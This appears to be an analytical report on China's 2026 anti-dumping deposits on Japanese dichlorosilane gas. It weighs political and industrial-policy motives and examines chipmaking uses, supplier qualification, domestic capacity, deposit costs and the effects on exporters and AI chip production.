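The measure may have more to do with China's effort to make its own chip materials than with Taiwan. Li (2026) said in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*, an article for the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, that the deposits could speed up Chinese chip factories' move to domestic suppliers. Guancha also linked the changing DCS market to China's development of its own semiconductor materials and equipment, but did not give this as the reason for the case.

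Both described effects or background and did not show that the ministry had this aim. Still, industrial policy explains some features of the case better than political pressure does. Tangshan Sunfar had wanted customers for its mostly idle plant for years before Takaichi spoke. Protection would help the company whatever happened over Taiwan, even though Japan's exporters would lose little business.

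But the deposits make the gas more expensive for Chinese chipmakers, which Beijing also wants to support. Guancha itself cited a European Commission warning that chip factories usually have to requalify materials when they change supplier, and may risk lower yields (fewer working chips from each wafer). So the policy makes sense only if domestic gas is good enough, or if factories can afford to keep buying from Japan while they test the domestic gas.

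Industrial policy also doesn't explain why the ministry opened the case on 7 January. For that, one needs either the Taiwan dispute or coincidence.

### Motives that would produce the same dates

These explanations can overlap. Tangshan Sunfar may have wanted protection for commercial reasons and filed in December because it expected a sympathetic hearing while relations with Japan were bad. The ministry may have welcomed the complaint as industrial policy and then chosen the opening date to add to the pressure on Tokyo. If so, the Taiwan dispute affected the timing of the case more than whether it happened. I think this is somewhat more likely than either a purely commercial case or one that Beijing ordered in response to Takaichi, but there is no direct evidence for it.

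The order of events doesn't show which of these possibilities is right, because all of them fit a complaint in December and an investigation in January. Drafts of the complaint from before November would be strong evidence against the idea that Beijing ordered it. Messages from officials encouraging Tangshan Sunfar to file after Takaichi's remarks would be strong evidence for it, but no such drafts or messages are public.

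China's anti-dumping case against Australian barley began before the two countries quarrelled over Covid-19, but it later came to look political. The Commerce Ministry opened the investigation in November 2018 and imposed duties of 73.6% in May 2020, weeks after Australia called for an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Many people saw the duties as punishment. China removed them in August 2023, when relations had improved and Australia had suspended its WTO complaint, and that ending made the political explanation much more convincing.

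The DCS case could provide similar evidence. If China dropped it soon after a settlement with Takaichi, without new findings about prices or injury, that would be a stronger sign of political motive than anything in the timeline so far. A final duty imposed while relations stay bad would be much weaker evidence, since a ministry concerned only with protecting Tangshan Sunfar might also impose one.

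## Evidence from chipmaking: whether Chinese factories can replace the Japanese gas

Chinese producers already have enough equipment to make nearly all the DCS that China uses, but chip factories still have to approve much more of the Chinese gas before they can stop buying from Japan, and that could take years. Meanwhile, the deposits cost chipmakers very little. A factory would face serious trouble only if it lost Japanese gas for a production step with no approved alternative, and no chipmaker is known to have reported this.

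### How producers make the gas

Most DCS starts as trichlorosilane (SiHCl3), a liquid that the solar industry also uses in large amounts to make pure silicon. Over a catalyst, pairs of trichlorosilane molecules exchange a hydrogen atom for a chlorine atom:

2 SiHCl3 → SiH2Cl2 + SiCl4

Only about a tenth of the mixture turns into DCS on each pass. The producer then distils the mixture to separate the DCS and reuses the unreacted trichlorosilane. The separation is fairly easy because DCS boils at about 8°C, trichlorosilane at 32°C and silicon tetrachloride (SiCl4) at 58°C. Each kilogram of DCS takes about 2.7 kilograms of trichlorosilane and leaves 1.7 kilograms of silicon tetrachloride.

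Tangshan Sunfar's parent is well placed for this because it had 13% of the Chinese trichlorosilane market, according to the broker's study *三氯氢硅龙头打造电子特气第二成长曲线*, and had already moved into silicon tetrachloride for optical fibre. At full capacity, the 500-tonne DCS plant would use about 1,340 tonnes of trichlorosilane a year, which is little by solar industry standards, so raw material is unlikely to limit Chinese supply.

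Producers can also recover DCS as a by-product of making polysilicon. The Commerce Ministry said in its ruling that Chinese and Japanese companies both use these two routes, and that it found no evidence that the choice of route alone makes the gases different.

Removing the last traces of impurity is harder than making the gas. Boron and phosphorus cause particular trouble because tiny amounts change how well silicon conducts electricity. Boron trichloride is hard to remove because it boils at about 12.5°C, so close to the boiling point of DCS that ordinary distillation separates the two poorly.

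The anti-dumping case covers any DCS purer than 99%, which allows up to 10,000 parts per million of impurities, but chip factories need much purer gas. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reported that the Chinese companies Tangshan Sunfar and Yoke Technology make DCS that is at least 99.9999% pure, with no more than one part per million of impurities.

Even that figure doesn't settle whether a gas is good enough. A cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. If the whole one part per million were boron, and it entered the film in the same proportion, the film would contain:

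5 × 10²² × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁶ boron atoms per cubic centimetre

That is about 50 times the amount in a lightly doped silicon layer, to which a factory has deliberately added very little boron. A buyer therefore needs a separate limit for each harmful element and evidence that every cylinder meets these limits.

### Depositing silicon nitride

In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on a hot surface and leave a solid film. To make silicon nitride, a hard insulating material, a factory typically loads a hundred or more wafers into a furnace, pumps out the air and heats them to between 700 and 800°C. It then lets in DCS and ammonia:

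3 SiH2Cl2 + 4 NH3 → Si3N4 + 6 HCl + 6 H2

The low pressure helps the gases spread between the wafers and into narrow trenches before they react, so the film grows to an even thickness. Pumps carry off the hydrogen and hydrogen chloride. Some of the hydrogen chloride combines with leftover ammonia to form ammonium chloride, a powder that can block the exhaust pipes, so factories design their equipment to deal with it.

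A film 50 nanometres thick on both sides of a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 0.02 grams and would take about 0.05 grams of DCS if all the gas reacted. Real furnaces use more because much of the gas passes through unreacted, and a wafer may need several such layers. Even so, the small amount needed per layer helps explain why the whole Chinese chip industry used only 446 tonnes in 2024.

For the thinnest films, factories can alternate pulses of DCS and ammonia, building up the nitride roughly one layer of atoms at a time.

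### Growing epitaxial silicon

Epitaxy extends a crystal, with each new atom lining up with those beneath it. To grow plain silicon on a wafer, a factory passes DCS and hydrogen over it, usually at more than 1,000°C. The overall reaction is:

SiH2Cl2 → Si + 2 HCl

Hydrogen chloride can also react with silicon and turn it back into gas. Engineers use this to grow silicon only where they want it. Atoms that land on bare silicon mostly stay in the crystal, while those that land on neighbouring oxide or nitride form loose clusters, which the hydrogen chloride removes. Logic chipmakers use the same method, at lower temperatures and with a germanium gas added, to grow silicon-germanium beside the gates of some transistors.

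An epitaxial layer often becomes part of the transistor, so impurities in the gas directly affect how the chip works. A nitride mask that the factory later strips off can tolerate more impurities. A chipmaker might therefore accept a new supplier's gas for masks long before using it for epitaxy.

### Where the films sit in a chip

According to Xinhua's English report, the ministry says the gas is used for epitaxial silicon, silicon carbide, silicon nitride, silicon oxide and polysilicon films in logic, memory and analog chips.

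| Chip | Typical film | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Silicon nitride beside the gate | Keeps the gate apart from neighbouring electrical contacts |
| Logic | Epitaxial silicon-germanium | Helps current flow through some transistors |
| DRAM (working memory) | Silicon nitride around wiring and capacitors | Insulates the wiring and supports tall, thin capacitors |
| NAND flash (storage) | A thin silicon nitride layer | Traps the electric charge that stores data |

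Such films are common in these places, but factories don't make all of them from DCS. Manufacturers rarely publish which gas they use at each step, so people outside the industry can't count how many steps in a particular Chinese factory depend on DCS.

### Other gases that could do the job

Several other silicon compounds can form similar films.

| Film | Possible alternative | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
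| Silicon nitride | Silane (SiH4) with plasma | Works at lower temperatures, but leaves more hydrogen in the film and covers deep trenches less evenly |
| Silicon nitride | Hexachlorodisilane (Si2Cl6) | Works at lower temperatures, but usually costs more |
| Epitaxial silicon | Trichlorosilane or silicon tetrachloride | Needs higher temperatures, which can damage structures already on the wafer |
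| Epitaxial silicon | Silane | Needs added hydrogen chloride or chlorine to keep silicon off the surrounding insulator |
| Silicon oxide | Silane or TEOS, a liquid silicon compound | Gives films of different density and coverage |
| Polysilicon | Silane | Already the usual choice, so few factories would need to switch |

A factory that switches to a different gas has to find new temperatures, pressures and flow rates, and may need different equipment. Then it has to prove that the finished chips still work. Buying DCS from another producer avoids most of that work, so it is the more realistic option for a factory already running.

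### The dispute over quality

Shin-Etsu and the Air Liquide side claimed the Japanese gas was of higher quality but sent no documents to support this, while the ministry had evidence that several chipmakers bought both Japanese and Chinese gas. According to the ruling, Tangshan Sunfar also submitted quality measurements and evidence that customers in several fields of chipmaking accepted its gas.

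Chipmakers guard their production results closely, so it isn't surprising that the exporters did not know their customers' figures. But the exporters could have sent analyses of their own gas or records of its impurity levels over several years, and because they sent neither, their claim is unsupported.

The ministry published no breakdown by production step and named none of the customers, so its evidence does not show whether chipmakers can substitute one gas for the other. A chipmaker that buys both may use Japanese DCS for epitaxy and Chinese DCS for less demanding films, in which case neither could immediately replace the other. The ministry's finding that the gases compete is enough for the legal test of a like product, but it does not establish whether Chinese gas will work in a particular machine, which a factory manager needs to know.

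The little outside evidence on quality favours the Chinese producers. According to TrendForce, major Chinese chipmakers have verified the gas from Tangshan Sunfar and Yoke, though it did not say which chipmakers or for which films. The broker's study said the Sunfar group's silicon gases match Japanese and American products, but also that the industry depends heavily on suppliers such as Shin-Etsu and the American company Dow. The broker recommends the group's shares, so it is not a neutral judge of its products.

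Sales are better evidence. Tangshan Sunfar's market share implies that it sold between 32 and 44 tonnes in the first half of 2025. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press reported in *商务部初步认定日本二氯二氢硅存在倾销 国产电子特气迎增长机遇* (2026) that the group was supplying customers in bulk. Chipmakers don't buy that much gas for laboratory tests, so some of them must be using it in production.

### How long qualification takes

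Qualification is slow because a chip factory has to test a gas itself rather than rely on a certificate. It usually inspects the supplier's plant, analyses samples and tries the gas on test wafers. If the results are good, it makes a small number of real chips. A wafer can spend two or three months in the factory before anyone can test the finished chips, and durability tests take longer. If a result is disappointing, the supplier may have to start again.

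Huxiu said only that the process usually takes a fairly long time. Huate Gas, a Chinese supplier of specialty gases, estimated in its 2019 listing prospectus that the process takes two to three years for chipmakers and one to two years for display panel makers.

Tangshan Sunfar has been through the approval process with several customers. Getting its gas approved for another production step at one of them should be quicker than starting with a new customer, because the existing customer already knows Tangshan Sunfar's plant and gas.

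Newer producers are further behind. Jinhong Gas said in January 2026 that it was working on tests with chip customers, according to 东方财富网. If those tests take two years, they will end in early 2028, well after the last possible day for the deposits. Heyuan Gas had planned to begin qualification only in the first half of 2026. In its half-year report, it predicted that customers would speed up their tests to protect themselves against a loss of foreign supply. The prediction is plausible, but Heyuan has a commercial interest in making it.

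The deposits will probably affect new production lines more than old ones. Huxiu expected chipmakers to favour domestic gas for new and expanding lines, while established factories would not immediately drop suppliers they had used for years. Chipmakers have to qualify every material for a new line anyway, so choosing a Chinese producer adds less work.

### Capacity and suppliers outside Japan

Tangshan Sunfar used about 26% of its 500 tonnes of capacity in 2025. On paper, that leaves:

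500 × (1 − 0.2635) ≈ 368 tonnes a year

Japanese suppliers sold 146 tonnes in China in the first half of 2025, or about 292 tonnes at an annual rate. This plant's idle capacity alone could replace all of that supply, and Jinhong's planned 200 tonnes would provide extra.

The calculation assumes that the plant can run at its full listed rate and still make gas good enough for every customer. The plant has never come close to that output. Even Huxiu, which is sympathetic to the domestic producers, said they still had to prove they could control impurities and keep batches consistent as they expanded.

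Replacing the Japanese gas entirely would also leave chipmakers heavily dependent on a single plant in Tangshan, at least until Jinhong and others qualify. A fire or a contaminated batch there could affect many factories at once, so even a chipmaker satisfied with Tangshan Sunfar's gas has good reason to keep buying some from Japan.

REC Silicon in the United States and SK Specialty in South Korea have also sold DCS, and the deposits don't apply to gas made outside Japan. A factory would still have to qualify an unfamiliar producer. In the first half of 2025, other countries or existing stocks must have supplied at least 25 tonnes, a tenth of the Chinese market.

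How much these suppliers could add is unclear. Stan found estimates of Japan's share of the world market ranging from under a tenth to three quarters, but none had a primary source. Stan therefore followed the Associated Press in calling Japan the leading producer of ultrapure DCS for chips. The ministry's market figures are a more reliable measure of China's dependence.

### What the deposits cost

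If all the Japanese DCS sold in China in 2024, worth about 65 million yuan ($9 million), had paid the highest rate, a year of deposits would have come to:

65.3 million × 0.992 × 1.13 ≈ 73 million yuan, or about $10 million

| Cash deposit, including VAT | At 99.2% | At 80.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Per kilogram | 250 yuan | 204 yuan |
| Four months of imports | 24 million yuan | 20 million yuan |
| Nine months of imports | 55 million yuan | 45 million yuan |
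| One year of imports | 73 million yuan | 60 million yuan |

The one-year figure is deliberately high. Chinese law doesn't allow deposits to run for a full year, Denal Silane's gas is subject to the lower rate, and the figure uses the end-customer price of 223 yuan per kilogram, which should normally be above the customs value.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, reported revenue of about 24.2 billion yuan for 2024 in its listing prospectus. The largest yearly deposit on Japanese DCS for all of China would be about 0.3% of that. CXMT would pay only its own share, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was higher than in all of 2024.

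While the deposits remain refundable, their main cost is financing. Borrowing 73 million yuan for a year at an assumed interest rate of 4% would cost 2.9 million yuan. If China imposes a final duty, the duty is not refunded, but a chipmaker can normally reclaim the VAT.

The cost per wafer is smaller still. SEMI, an association of chip equipment and materials companies, forecast in January 2024 that Chinese factories would be able to process 8.6 million wafers a month that year, counting larger and smaller wafers as their equivalent in 200-millimetre ones. Dividing China's DCS use by that capacity gives an average of 4.3 grams per wafer:

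446,000 kg ÷ (8.6 million × 12) ≈ 0.0043 kg

At the Japanese price, the 4.3 grams of gas for an average wafer cost about 1 yuan, and the deposit adds slightly more than 1 yuan. A wafer may use more gas than this, because factories don't run at full capacity and advanced wafers may need far more than average. But even at ten times the average, the gas and deposit together would cost about 20 yuan for a wafer that may sell for thousands of dollars.

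Such small amounts give chipmakers little reason to rush into using a substitute. A factory that buys 10 tonnes of Shin-Etsu's gas a year would pay deposits of about 2.5 million yuan. It would lose the same amount, with no chance of a refund, if a poorly tested substitute spoiled 125 wafers worth 20,000 yuan each. A large chipmaker could easily afford to keep importing, though Stan's description of the rate as close to prohibitive may fit a distributor that has to find the cash.

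### What a shortage would cost

CXMT's 2024 revenue averaged about 66 million yuan a day, slightly more than China spent on Japanese DCS in that whole year. A factory that had to stop for lack of the gas could therefore lose far more than it would pay in deposits.

Stan wrote that a factory that cannot get DCS "cannot run". That is true of a factory that needs the gas at an essential step and has neither stocks nor a qualified substitute. The deposits alone don't cut off supply, since the trade remains legal. Factories could lose access if distributors stopped handling the gas, Japanese suppliers gave up on the market, or either government restricted the trade. There are no known reports of any of these.

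Stocks could cover a short interruption, but chipmakers don't publish how much DCS they keep. The gas is flammable and toxic, so a large reserve is expensive to store safely. Tangshan Sunfar's stocks in mid-2025 were 2.22 times their level at the end of 2022, according to the ministry's index.

That index gives a rough range for the company's stock in tonnes. In 2023 it rose by 86 points, while the company made at most 43 tonnes more than it sold in China, so one point is no more than about 0.5 tonnes. In the first half of 2024 the index fell by 55 points, while Chinese sales exceeded output by at least 3 tonnes, so one point is at least 0.056 tonnes. The stock in mid-2025 was between about 12 and 110 tonnes. Japanese suppliers sold about 24 tonnes a month in China, so this stock would have replaced their gas for between two weeks and four and a half months, if customers had approved the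 company's gas. The stock estimate is also more than a year old.

There are no known public data on DCS prices in China since the deposits began, and no chipmaker is known to have announced a shortage or a change of supplier. Shares in Tangshan Sunfar's parent and in Xin'an Chemical, another Chinese silicon producer, rose by the daily limit on 8 September, according to 东方财富网's *又一电子特气火了！二氯二氢硅相关个股梳理* (2026). The rise shows that investors expected these companies to benefit, but it does not measure their sales of the gas to factories since then.

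Tangshan Sunfar could use the deposits to raise its price, since a kilogram of Japanese gas now requires about 473 yuan in cash before ordinary taxes. But its idle capacity gives it a reason to sell more gas rather than charge more, and chipmakers know that more Chinese plants are coming. The price could therefore rise or fall.

### Japanese exporters

All the Japanese DCS sold in China in 2024 was worth about ¥1.4 billion. That is roughly 0.05% of Shin-Etsu's sales of about ¥2.6 trillion in the year to March 2025, which is consistent with the company's statement that it expected no major impact. Even if Denal Silane had made all of those DCS sales, they would equal only about 0.35% of the roughly ¥400 billion in sales at Denka, its majority owner.

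Denal Silane is a much smaller company, and losing Chinese customers could hurt it more. It could try to sell the gas elsewhere, but chip factories in other countries that don't already use it would need to approve it first. The longer-term danger for both producers is that a Chinese factory that has spent two years approving domestic gas has little reason to switch back once the duties end.

### Memory and processors for AI

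The deposits apply only to gas entering China. The leading AI processors, including Nvidia's, come mainly from factories in Taiwan, and most of the high-bandwidth memory used beside them (stacks of DRAM chips) also comes from outside China. The factories that make these chips can buy Japanese DCS without paying the deposits. If Japanese producers sold less in China, they might have more gas to sell to those factories.

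Factories inside China are more exposed. Chinese AI processors and DRAM need the kinds of film that DCS can form, and the Japanese exporters said their gas was used to make advanced chips. But neither the exporters nor the ministry named an AI chip factory that uses the Japanese gas, and the ministry did not say whether Tangshan Sunfar supplies any AI chip factories. Cailian Press quoted the broker Everbright Securities as saying that demand for computing power was driving growth in semiconductor materials generally, but gave no figure for DCS.

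The deposits amount to a few yuan per wafer, too little to noticeably affect the price of an AI processor or a memory chip. An interruption in supply could reduce output at a Chinese factory that relies on Japanese gas for a critical film. Estimating the loss would require knowing the factory's stocks, its qualified suppliers and the steps at which it uses DCS, none of which is public.
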